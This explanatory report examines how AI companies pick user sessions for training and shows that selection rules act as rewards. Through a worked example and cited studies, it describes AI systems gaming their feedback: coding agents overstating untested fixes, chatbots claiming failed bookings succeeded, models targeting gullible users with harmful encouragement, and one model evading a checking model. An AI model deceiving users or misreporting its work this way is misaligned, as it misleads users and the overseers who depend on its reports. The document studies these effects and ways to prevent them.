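# Who decides which user sessions train an AI model, and who should review that choice

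## How product usage becomes training data

Companies usually train an AI assistant in two stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, researchers turn that general model into a usable assistant by giving it examples of good behaviour to imitate and rewarding its better attempts. For a long time, most post-training material came from public text and code and from people paid to write or rank answers. Product usage is another source, because the company can record the request, the model's work and the user's reaction whenever someone uses a chatbot or a coding agent (a program that reads and edits files and runs commands for a developer).

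A session is a record of one conversation or one agent task, and usage-derived training data consists of training examples made from sessions. A popular product generates far more sessions than the company can train on, and the model fails in many of them. The company therefore needs a selection rule, which is the set of written or coded criteria that determine which sessions enter training and how much weight each one gets.

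### What the companies' policies allow

Training on usage is now common. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study by Stanford University researchers, compared the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Makers of coding tools have similar terms. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on its personal plans whether their chats and coding sessions could train its Claude models (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*). If a user agrees, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. Users still had this choice in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

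In March 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-hosting company, announced that from April 24 it would train on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes a similar opt-out that covers both ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, may store and train on prompts, code and editor actions when a user turns off "Privacy Mode", according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

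GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI all exclude business accounts from training by default, so the sessions available to them skew towards individuals on free and personal plans before anyone writes a selection rule. Their policies cover what a company may do with a session but include very little about how it chooses one session over another. Engineering papers and company blog posts are better sources on how sessions are chosen.

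### One session, from request to label

Suppose a developer on a personal plan asks a coding agent to fix a function that reads dates in the wrong order. The agent opens some files, edits the function and runs the tests. The developer replies that the fix broke the export page. The agent tries again. The developer keeps the second edit and asks for something else.

Logging comes first, because nobody can select sessions based on something the log leaves out. GitHub says it may collect a Copilot user's inputs, the suggestions they accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names, repository structure, navigation patterns and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In November 2025, GitHub described how it built a model to predict a developer's next edit. It first trained the model on pull requests, the finished changes that developers submit for review. These contain no abandoned edits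 and almost no cases where the right move is to leave the code alone, and the resulting model was so cautious that it did worse than an off-the-shelf one. GitHub then recorded live editing sessions from internal volunteers, and a model trained on those beat the off-the-shelf models. In the date example, a log that kept only the final file would lose the broken export page.

Next the company checks whether it may use the session. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists four cases in which it may: the user has allowed it, the company's systems have flagged the conversation for safety review, the user has sent feedback, or the user has joined a programme that includes training. OpenAI may likewise train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, even if they have opted out of training.

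The company then has to remove private and unsafe material. Anthropic detaches the session from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data, and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) promises similar filtering and de-identification. Meta has given the fullest public account of this stage and most later ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its pipeline checks user traffic for identifying details and runs safety classifiers on it before any annotator or training run receives it. The characters are meant for entertainment and company, so Meta's goals differ from those of a coding tool, but the process is much the same.

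The remaining data needs a success label, which marks a session, or part of one, as good. A fixed rule, a person or another model can supply the label. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes using a model to judge 125,528 coding-agent sessions. The model marked the user's reaction in each round as positive, neutral or negative. It had to cite the user's own words as evidence, and it recorded separately whether the user's verdict was fair. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. Users complain about an agent's mistakes but move on without comment when it succeeds. Under this scheme, the first date fix would count as negative and the second, successful one probably as neutral.

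Nie and colleagues then sample the conversations, grouping similar prompts and dropping near-duplicates so that the most common requests do not dominate. They take no more than 3% of the conversations from any one character. At least 10% of the samples are opening exchanges, because first impressions matter to the product.

### How a session enters training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate chosen responses, which here come from user sessions. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in an example, training reduces −w · log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token based on the preceding tokens and w is a weight, normally 1. In one version of its method, the Qwen Team set w to 1.2 for positive stretches of a session, 1.0 for neutral ones and 0.8 for negative ones, so the model still learned from the failed date fix, but slightly less.

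A model can also learn to imitate text that comes from users' work. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies code completion, where a model suggests code at the cursor, using data from developers at Tencent Cloud. The system records the code before and after the cursor when a suggestion is requested, then waits until the developer leaves that spot. A second model trims whatever code is now between those two passages to the length of a sensible suggestion, and the result becomes the training target. This method implicitly counts code as successful if a professional left it in place. Developers' acceptance of suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

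Imitation can only make a model copy an example more or less strongly, so it cannot steer the model away from a bad one. The Qwen Team therefore also tried a form of preference learning, which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting point. Training makes the parts of a session that users approved of more likely than they were in the frozen copy, and the parts they rejected less likely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, the resulting model solved 59.8% of the problems, compared with 54.2% after plain fine-tuning on the same sessions.

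A reward model predicts how good a response is, and its score can serve as the reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. Nie and colleagues built two kinds. For the first, annotators compared pairs of responses, many of them to conversations drawn from user traffic. Training minimised −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the reward model's score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so the loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. The second kind learns from records of what users did next, and predicts a user signal, meaning a recorded action that the company reads as approval or disapproval. One of these models estimates the chance that the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, and another estimates the chance of a thumbs-up.

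In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company combines many reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. A user session often supplies the prompt. Meta's team takes a real conversation up to some point, has the new model write the next reply and scores that reply. The team favours conversations on which the current model scores badly or unevenly. The user's reaction can also supply the reward directly, as it does at Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor ships a retrained model as often as every five hours.

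Rejection sampling combines scoring with imitation. For each prompt from user traffic, Nie and colleagues generate several responses, score them with a reward model and keep the best one if it clears a fixed threshold. They then fine-tune on the responses they kept, and rebuild the set from recent traffic for each new model. The training examples include the user's side of the session but not the reply the user originally received. Of the five user signals the team tried, it ended up using only continued conversation and thumbs-up to help choose examples at this stage.

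### Testing and release

A newly trained model must pass a set of checks, called the release review, before users receive it. The review usually begins offline, with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials by staff. Many companies then run an A/B test, giving randomly chosen users the new version and comparing their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic for a week and compared engagement breadth (how regularly people used the product) and engagement depth (how much people used it, among those who used it at all). Meta also requires a model to pass automated safety evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

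Companies use different metrics to decide which coding models to release. GitHub tracks how often developers accept or hide the suggestions of its next-edit model, and how fast the suggestions arrive. It tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and released none, because none was strong enough to replace the model it had shipped in May. For ordinary code completion, GitHub once aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate. It concluded that this could favour many short, easy suggestions, and according to its *The road to better completions*, it now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. Test results are not always enough to decide a release. Before its April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI had to weigh good A/B results against the unease of some expert testers. It released the update and withdrew it within days.

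Once released, the new model produces the sessions from which the company will train the next one.

### The decisions, and who could make them

At least five choices along this route affect what the model learns. More than one kind of team could plausibly make each of them.

| Decision | A published example | Teams that could make it |
|---|---|---|
| What the product logs | Accepted and modified suggestions, file names, navigation patterns (GitHub) | Product, data science, legal and privacy |
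| What counts as success | A judge model's reading of the user's reaction (*The Verification Horizon*) | Product, growth, data science, post-training |
| What the company discards | Near-duplicates and anything that fails a privacy or safety check (Nie and colleagues) | Post-training, safety, legal and privacy |
| How much weight the data gets | 1.2, 1.0 or 0.8, depending on the user's reaction (*The Verification Horizon*) | Post-training, data science |
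| Which test result decides release | Statistically significant gains among real users (GitHub) | Product, growth, data science, safety |

Product managers decide what the tool is for and often which metric is used to judge improvement. A growth team tries to attract more users and bring them back more often. Data scientists define the metrics and run the A/B tests. The post-training team builds the datasets and reward models and trains the model that the company releases. Safety or alignment staff look for harmful or unintended behaviour, mostly by testing models. Lawyers and privacy specialists decide whether the company may use the data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, for instance, mentions a completed data protection impact assessment, which is a formal study of the risks to the people whose data a company processes.

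These jobs overlap. A growth team may define a measure of engagement to track the health of the product, and a post-training team may later use it to pick training examples. The growth team has then helped decide what the model learns, even if nobody on that team thinks of the job as training, because a rule for picking examples works much like a reward. A privacy review may correctly establish that the company can use the date-fixing session, but that doesn't show the session is a good example for the next model to learn from. This leaves open who sets the selection rule and who checks it.

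## Why a selection rule acts as a reward

A selection rule affects a model much as a reward does, even if the rule contains no number for training to increase. Suppose each kept session has a reward of 1 and each discarded session has a reward of 0. Under certain conditions, training the model to imitate the kept sessions also raises its expected reward.

Qin and Springenberg (2025) set out the argument for language models in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. They build on mathematics known as reward-weighted regression, which goes back at least to 1997. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) had already described the link from the other direction in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*.

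### The derivation

Let s be a session, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the output of any tools. Let p_old(s) be the probability that the deployed model, in the hands of its users, produces that session. Let p_θ(s) be the same probability for the model in training, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Finally, let k(s) be 1 if the rule keeps the session and 0 if it discards it. The expected reward is then

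J(θ) = Σ p_θ(s) · k(s)

where Σ means adding up over all possible sessions. Because k(s) is always 1 or 0, J(θ) is just the chance that a session with the model in training would pass the rule.

The company can't estimate J(θ) directly from its logs, because the old model produced the logged sessions. Importance weighting gets round this by multiplying and dividing each term by p_old(s):

J(θ) = Σ p_old(s) · u(s) · k(s), where u(s) = p_θ(s) / p_old(s)

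This is an average over the old sessions, where u(s) is how many times more likely the model in training is to produce session s than the old model was. The step only works if the old model had some chance of producing anything the model in training might produce. It also assumes that users and tools react to the same text as they did before, so their contributions cancel and u(s) depends only on what the model itself wrote.

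The next step uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where log is the natural logarithm. It holds for every positive u, and the two sides are equal only when u is 1. Since k(s) is never negative, substituting the smaller quantity for u(s) gives

J(θ) ≥ Σ p_old(s) · k(s) · [1 + log p_θ(s) − log p_old(s)]

Only log p_θ(s) depends on θ. Write K for the average keep rate, which is the share of old sessions that the rule keeps, and C for everything that training can't change. Then

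J(θ) ≥ K · (the average of log p_θ(s) over the kept sessions) + C

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the average in brackets. With its sign reversed, this average is the usual −log p loss, summed over the model's tokens in each kept session, plus a constant for the user's and tools' parts. Imitating the kept sessions therefore maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof line by line for a reward of 1 when a response matches a reference answer and 0 when it doesn't.

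If training starts from the old model, u(s) is 1 for every session at that moment, so the lower bound on the right-hand side equals J(θ). Any training that raises the bound above this starting value must therefore leave J(θ) higher than it was at the start. Partway through a run, J(θ) can stay the same or fall while the bound rises, but it can't end up below where it began.

At the first step, imitation and reinforcement learning push the model in the same direction. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reinforcement learning update as an average over the model's own outputs, where each output contributes its reward times the change that would make it more likely. If the reward is 1 or 0, the discarded outputs contribute nothing, and the average equals the imitation update on the kept outputs multiplied by K. The two methods diverge later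 because, as Qin and Springenberg point out, the bound becomes looser as the model moves away from the one that produced the data.

The argument works for any non-negative reward, not just 1 or 0, so training weights like the Qwen Team's act roughly as a graded reward.

### What repeated selection does

Users don't react to the same behaviour in the same way every time, so a rule based on their reactions will keep some examples of a behaviour and discard others. Each behaviour therefore has a keep rate. If the new model learns the mix of behaviours in the kept data exactly, then

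new share = old share × keep rate ÷ average keep rate

A behaviour becomes more common if its keep rate is above the average and less common if it is below. The overall strictness of the rule makes no difference, because keeping a tenth as many sessions of every kind would leave each behaviour's share of the kept sessions unchanged.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study an update of the same form in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. Their selector draws several outputs from the model and picks one, with better-scoring outputs more likely to be picked. They too assume exact learning, which they describe as an idealisation.

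An invented example shows how quickly a selection rule can change the mix of behaviors in the training data. A coding agent has changed some code and tested only part of it. In 60% of such sessions, it reports this honestly, telling the user that it fixed the date function but hasn't checked the export page. In 30%, it overstates the result and says that everything works. In the other 10%, it asks a clarifying question before going ahead. The company keeps a session if the user's next message sounds satisfied. Users like good news, and many won't discover a broken export page until later, so the rule keeps 80% of the overstated reports, 50% of the honest ones and 20% of the clarifying questions.

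The kept sessions then consist of:

- honest reports: 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30
- overstated reports: 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24
- clarifying questions: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

These add up to 0.56, the average keep rate. Dividing each number by 0.56 gives new shares of about 54%, 43% and 4%. If the company applies the same rule to the new model's sessions and trains again, the shares become about 43%, 55% and 1%. After two rounds the agent overstates its work more often than it reports honestly, although nobody wrote a reward for overstatement. The share of honest reports fell because the rule kept only half of them, which is below the average keep rate.

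The average keep rate meanwhile rises from 56% to 62% and then to 66%. (The derivation's lower bound guarantees only 59% after the first round, so it is somewhat loose here.) A team that watched only the keep rate would think the agent was getting better. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that the expected score in general rises from round to round, even when the people selecting have varied tastes. With one fixed criterion and no other data, the model ends up producing only the outputs that score highest. In the example, overstatement would reach about 98% after ten rounds.

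Suppose the rule also compares the agent's claims with the log of the commands it ran, and discards any session in which the agent reports a test it never ran. If this catches seven out of every eight overstated reports that would otherwise have passed, their keep rate falls from 80% to 10%, while the other keep rates stay the same. The result depends on whether the check misses reports at random or always misses the same kind, such as claims that no log can confirm or refute.

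| Shares of honest reports / overstated reports / clarifying questions, in % | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's reaction only | 60 / 30 / 10 | 54 / 43 / 4 | 43 / 55 / 1 | 33 / 67 / 0 |
| Claims checked, misses at random | 60 / 30 / 10 | 86 / 9 / 6 | 96 / 2 / 3 | 99 / 0 / 1 |
| Claims checked, same kind always missed | 60 / 30 / 10 | 86 / 9 / 6 | 84 / 13 / 2 | 79 / 20 / 1 |

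(Rounding means that some entries don't add up to 100.)

If the check misses overstated reports at random, even a mediocre check is enough. Honest reports gain on overstated ones once it catches more than three in eight of the overstated reports that would otherwise have passed. If the check always misses the same kind of overstatement, the first round looks just as good, but every overstatement that survives it is of that kind, and the rule keeps those 80% of the time. Overstatement then recovers and overtakes honest reporting in the sixth round, compared with the second round without a check. This is a simple case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

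Clarifying questions nearly disappear under all three rules. Checking the agent's claims doesn't help preserve them, because an agent that is still asking questions hasn't made any claims to check. The company would have to notice that the questions were disappearing and change the rule to keep more of them.

### Where the equivalence weakens

The example depends on large differences between keep rates. A rule that keeps every behaviour at the same rate rewards none of them, however much data it discards. Random sampling does this, and a filter for personal details may come close. Some rules that look neutral probably aren't. For example, a rule that drops long sessions could penalise honest reports, because admitting that part of the work is untested tends to prompt more work and lengthen the session.

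#### Choosing prompts and choosing responses

Many selection rules choose prompts, the requests that the model will practise on. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, separates this from choosing among responses that a model has already written. A rule that depends only on the user's request gives every possible response to that request the same chance of entering training, but it affects which skills the model practises. In Meta's rejection sampling, for instance, the rule for sampling conversations sets the topics, and the reward model supplies the reward by picking the best response.

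A rule that judges whole sessions selects for both the kind of request and the agent's behavior. Users with easy requests are more often satisfied, so keeping satisfied users' sessions also keeps more easy requests. If an agent mostly overstates its work on easy tasks, part of the 80% keep rate in the example would be due to the easy tasks rather than the overstatement. Finding out what a rule rewards requires comparing keep rates across similar requests.

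Choosing responses affects training even when the company has written down an explicit reward. Kim and Barke study reinforcement learning in which hints or other guidance help a model produce more successful answers, and they show that this extra sampling changes the reward unless training corrects for it. In their example, two correct answers both earn a reward of 1. Guidance raises the first answer's frequency from 1% to 10% and lowers the second's from 4% to 2%, so training proceeds as if their rewards were 10 and ½.

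In one of their simulations, guidance made half-point answers 4.3 times as common and full-point answers rarer. Guided training without a correction got stuck at half a point, while ordinary training reached the full point. The distortion can also be useful. When they trained a small Qwen model on hard mathematics problems, guided sampling helped keep it from settling on the few problems it could already solve. The altered reward also shifts as the model changes, so nobody could write it down in advance as one fixed reward.

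#### Examples written by people

The derivation assumes that the old model produced the sessions. This is usually true of the agent's side of a session, but not of text that a person wrote, such as the finished code that Tencent's completion model learns from. Imitating a person's answer can still be described as reinforcement learning. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show that the implied reward is 0 for every answer except the person's exact one, which earns 1 divided by the model's probability of producing it. An improbable answer therefore causes a very large update. The paper calls this description "solely a theoretical lens".

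Training on a single expert answer for each request is also limited because the model gets no comparison between that answer and the alternatives, as Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *GFT*. In the worked example, by contrast, the rule compares three things the agent actually does and favours one. A selection rule for human examples still matters, since somebody decides whose work the model should copy, but it doesn't select among the model's own habits in the same way.

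Some researchers would say this concedes too much. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2025), supervised fine-tuning is mathematically the same as one form of IQ-Learn, a method for inferring the reward an expert seems to be pursuing. On that view, a model trained on human examples also learns a reward. But that reward comes from the experts' behaviour as a whole, so it is much harder to trace to a decision to keep one example and drop another.

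#### One round, or a small part of the data

If the company trains on selected sessions only once, overstatement in the example stops at 43%, which is a substantial change, but the agent still reports honestly more often than not. Real training may also fall well short of exact learning. The effect probably matters more for companies that often retrain on fresh sessions, as Meta and Cursor do.

Some developers limit the build-up by restarting from the same base model each round. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, does this to avoid drift and adds each round's verified sessions to those from earlier rounds. Restarting doesn't remove the effect if the newer sessions come from a model that earlier selection has shaped. In the example, training on equal amounts of kept data from rounds one and two would put overstatement at 49% instead of 55%.

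Mixing in other data helps more. Zhao and colleagues analyse a process in which a fixed share of each round's training data comes from an unchanging reference source, and find that the results are stable if that share is large enough. Suppose half the data in the example always had the original 60/30/10 mix. Overstatement would then rise to 36% after one round and 40% after two, and level off at about 43%. The added data would keep the agent from collapsing into a single behaviour, but the agent would still overstate its work about 1.4 times as often as at the start.

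Using more than one criterion can also prevent collapse. Falahati and colleagues let the selector switch at random between two scoring functions. If the two favour clearly different outputs, the model keeps producing both kinds, and the long-run share of each is close to the share of the time its scoring function was used. A company that used a satisfaction rule for 70% of its selections and an honesty rule for 30% could therefore end up with roughly a 70/30 split in the model's behaviour, which would make the balance between the rules an important design decision.

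#### Discarding a failure and penalising it

A selection rule can only keep or discard a session, so it can't give a negative reward. When it discards a bad session, the model gets no signal that the session was bad. The behaviour becomes rarer only because the model copies the sessions that were kept. If the model learned to match those sessions exactly, it would never produce behaviour that the rule always discards. But real models generalise from limited data, and the absence of a behaviour from that data is weak evidence against it.

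Qin and Springenberg illustrate the drawback with a choice between two levers. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right lever always succeeds. The original data contains equal numbers of pulls on each. Once the failures are removed, two-thirds of the remaining pulls are on the right lever, so a model that imitates them pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time and succeeds five times out of six. The best policy is to pull the right lever every time. Training reached that policy when they gave more weight to examples that the model had become more likely to produce.

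Penalties for failures can make training unstable. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, consider a reward of 1 for successes and −1 for failures, applied to sessions that an older model produced. The model can then raise its score without limit by making a recorded failure ever less likely, and without safeguards this eventually ruins the model. Dropping the failures makes training stable but keeps the model closer to the old one, which limits how much it can improve before the company has to collect new sessions. They instead keep the failures and reduce the weight of each one as the model becomes less likely to repeat it. On two sets of mathematics problems, this improved accuracy and got more out of the same data.

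Jiang and colleagues describe research in which penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. A company that only filters its data is therefore using a limited kind of reward, because filtering can't directly discourage anything. When a company uses penalties, discarding a bad session can give the model a better score than keeping it, because a discarded session counts as zero instead of a negative number. Cursor had this problem when it discarded broken tool calls.

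### What this means for who should decide

The derivation supports the fairly narrow conclusion that when someone sets a rule that keeps some of a model's behaviours more often than others, they partly decide what the next model is rewarded for. The questions engineers ask about a written reward therefore apply to the rule too, including which unwanted behaviours would score well and what the rule can't detect. Labelling a sample of sessions by behaviour and comparing the keep rates can give a first answer before any training. In the example, this would have revealed the gap between 80% and 50%.

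The size of the effect in any particular product depends on the keep rates, the number of rounds and the other training data, and companies rarely publish all three. The mathematics alone can't establish that size, or whether users reward overstatement. Testing whether they do requires experiments that compare user signals.

Showing that a selection rule acts as a reward does not settle which team should be in charge of it. The rule has the same effect whether a growth team or a safety team wrote it, and a growth team may well understand best why users give up on an agent. To conclude that the rule needs a safety review, one must also accept that companies should treat changes to a reward as relevant to safety. The argument is strongest against a company that already accepts this for its written rewards but treats session selection as routine data work. A company that doesn't review its written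 rewards could accept the whole derivation and still see no reason to change.

Pre-training text, interface design and even subscription prices affect either the model or the sessions it produces. If all of these counted as reward design, the term would be useless for deciding what to review. Selection rules deserve particular attention because they can favour some of the model's own responses over others, and because companies may reapply them with every new model. A satisfaction filter that a company uses for every release therefore needs much closer review than a privacy filter that keeps all behaviours at about the same rate.

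## What different definitions of a good session teach

The most direct way to test a success label is to label one set of conversations in several ways and compare the replies that result. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) did this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. They had 3.1 million of the bot's replies, sent between August 2022 and January 2023, and the users' responses. They judged each reply's success only by the user's next message, ignoring explicit ratings.

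### Several labels for the same conversations

Under the simplest label, a reply succeeded if the user wrote anything afterwards. Other labels required a message of at least 5 words, at least 20 words, or at least 5 words in a positive or joyful tone, as detected by existing text classifiers.

The researchers then used a method called sample-and-rerank. For each label, they trained a small model to predict from the conversation so far whether a given reply would succeed. BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate replies to each message and sent the one with the highest predicted chance of success. This can change a bot's behaviour a good deal. Suppose one in a hundred of its replies is a provocation, and the small model scores provocations higher than any other reply. The chance that 20 candidates include at least one provocation is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so provocations would go from 1% of replies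 to about 18%.

Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked them for unwanted traits.

| What counted as success | Lead over ordinary replies, in points | Controversial, % | Unfriendly, % | Off-topic, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot replies | n/a | 17 | 9 | 11.5 |
| No label (most probable of the 20) | +3 | 16 | 7 | 13.5 |
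| User replied | −1 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 16 |
| User wrote at least 20 words | +12 | 17 | 12.5 | 15 |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13 | 6 | 14.5 |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6 | 11 |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 12 |

(The lead is the share of comparisons the new reply won minus the share it lost.)

The bot gave controversial replies almost three times as often when any answer from the user counted as success as when only a joyful one did. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have been provoking people into writing one more message. When it instead picked the most probable of its 20 candidate replies, controversy stayed at about its usual level, so the change came from the labels rather than the extra sampling.

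The percentages all fall on whole or half points, which suggests about 200 replies per row. With so few, the rise from 17% to 24.5% could conceivably be chance, but the gap between 8.5% and 24.5% almost certainly isn't. The differences in unfriendliness are smaller and call for the same caution. Still, a company that chose its label by asking people which replies they preferred would have chosen a long message from the user, the label that had the biggest lead among crowdworkers but also tied for the most unfriendly replies.

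The experiment has other limits. BlenderBot itself never learned anything, because the small model only chose among replies that BlenderBot could already write. The experiment also ran for only one round, so it can't show what happens when a company collects new conversations and repeats the process. The researchers wanted to test the length of the remaining conversation as a label too, but they couldn't train a model to predict it. Fewer controversial replies may also have a downside, since a bot optimized for joy might avoid serious subjects such as injustice.

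More recently, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, put a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days to give directions. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family generated the robot's words, and a separate program chose among six speaking styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with short or detailed answers. After each conversation, the program updated its estimate of how often that style succeeded, and over time it favoured the styles that looked most promising.

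The researchers tried three definitions of success, with 480 conversations for each: a rating of at least 6 out of 7, a goodbye or thank-you at the end, and at least two exchanges. The program ended up favoring different styles under each definition. The three trials took place on different floors or at different times, so differences among the visitors may explain some of this, but the result agrees with BlenderBot's.

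### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further than reranking by training a version of Meta's Llama model to earn a particular reaction. They tested it on users of Meta AI, the company's general chatbot.

The reaction was a heart, which users can add by pressing and holding on a reply. The researchers admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", but they say it should also be plentiful, be easy to read as good or bad, and correlate with long-term satisfaction. Hearts appear on only about 0.1% of replies, but Meta has so much traffic that the team could still build a training set with 100,000 of them.

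The third criterion was retention, which the team defined as whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the product. Users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The team controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but can't establish that earning hearts makes people stay. People who already like a product may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

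Even if the link between hearts and retention were causal, it would be a weak reason to train on hearts. The most successful model in the experiment raised the share of replies that received a heart by 28%, from 0.1% to 0.128%. If an increase of ten percentage points improved the odds of retention by 8%, this increase of 0.028 points would improve them by about 0.02%.

The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. It then trained three versions of the chatbot using this model and two others, which scored helpfulness and safety based on paid annotators' judgements. In all three versions, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four responses and learned from the one that scored best.

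In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate chatbot received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive one 28% more. The 9.7% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% for the moderate chatbot and 16% for the aggressive one, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both.

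The chatbots became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also started saying goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to have one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. One user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and it answered that it had been nice chatting. Another typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time.

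Han and colleagues call this reward hacking in the aggressive version but report no visible reward hacking in the moderate one, because they didn't find it repeating itself in that way. That seems generous, since the moderate version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both versions asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline did. A team that judged these models by hearts alone would have released the aggressive one.

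The heart label and BlenderBot's "user replied" label also had nearly opposite effects. The bot that needed another message asked for information more often and became more provocative, whereas the one that needed a heart asked fewer questions and tried to end the conversation. Researchers at the same company had proposed both signals as signs of a satisfied user. (When Meta later trained its chat characters, it used continued conversation and thumbs-up.)

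The less visible problem is that the reward model sometimes gave proper refusals a low score, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down, even when it is right to do so. The team tried to remove such cases from the training data with a simple safety classifier. This helped only slightly, so they left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell, so this evidently wasn't enough. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

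The researchers suggest combining the rewards differently, so that a heart counts only if the reply also scores well on helpfulness. A goodbye would then earn credit at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. They had not tested this.

### When users reward the wrong thing

Needless goodbyes are irritating but mostly harmless. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for more serious effects by training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training, then repeatedly collected conversations and trained on the ratings. Their training method used both good and bad examples. They saw similar results in early trials with a variant of expert iteration, which imitates a model's best-rated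 outputs, so the problem probably doesn't depend on penalizing bad examples.

In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book something such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed the booking had succeeded. As with the coding agent that overstated its fix, the user rated the message before finding out whether it was true. In other settings, the trained models agreed with extreme political opinions and encouraged people to use drugs or steal.

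In conversations styled as therapy, the researchers made only some users reward such encouragement, and described these users to the model as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else normal advice. The other 98% of users didn't prevent this, because a model can learn to behave differently with each kind of user it can identify. According to Williams and colleagues, the result doesn't depend on telling the model outright that a user is gullible.

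They then tried two remedies. The first, mixing in standard safety data, improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. The second was a selection rule: another model checked each conversation and removed the harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This was harder for the checking model to detect as harmful. Ordinary tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth) often showed no change in the trained models.

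These experiments involved no real users. A small language model's guesses about what a troubled person would give a thumbs-up to are weak evidence of what such people do, and the researchers concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. They reply that only a small minority of real users would need to behave like the simulated ones. That is plausible for people who want encouragement, and more plausible for the failed booking, where any user who can't see the error might be pleased.

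#### A follow-up with hidden preferences

A model seldom gets a description of a real user's weaknesses. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the model can't tell what each user wants. The researchers trained a Qwen model on conversations with simulated users about personal problems, and based the reward on the user's emotional state at the end of each conversation. They varied, from 0 to 50%, the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

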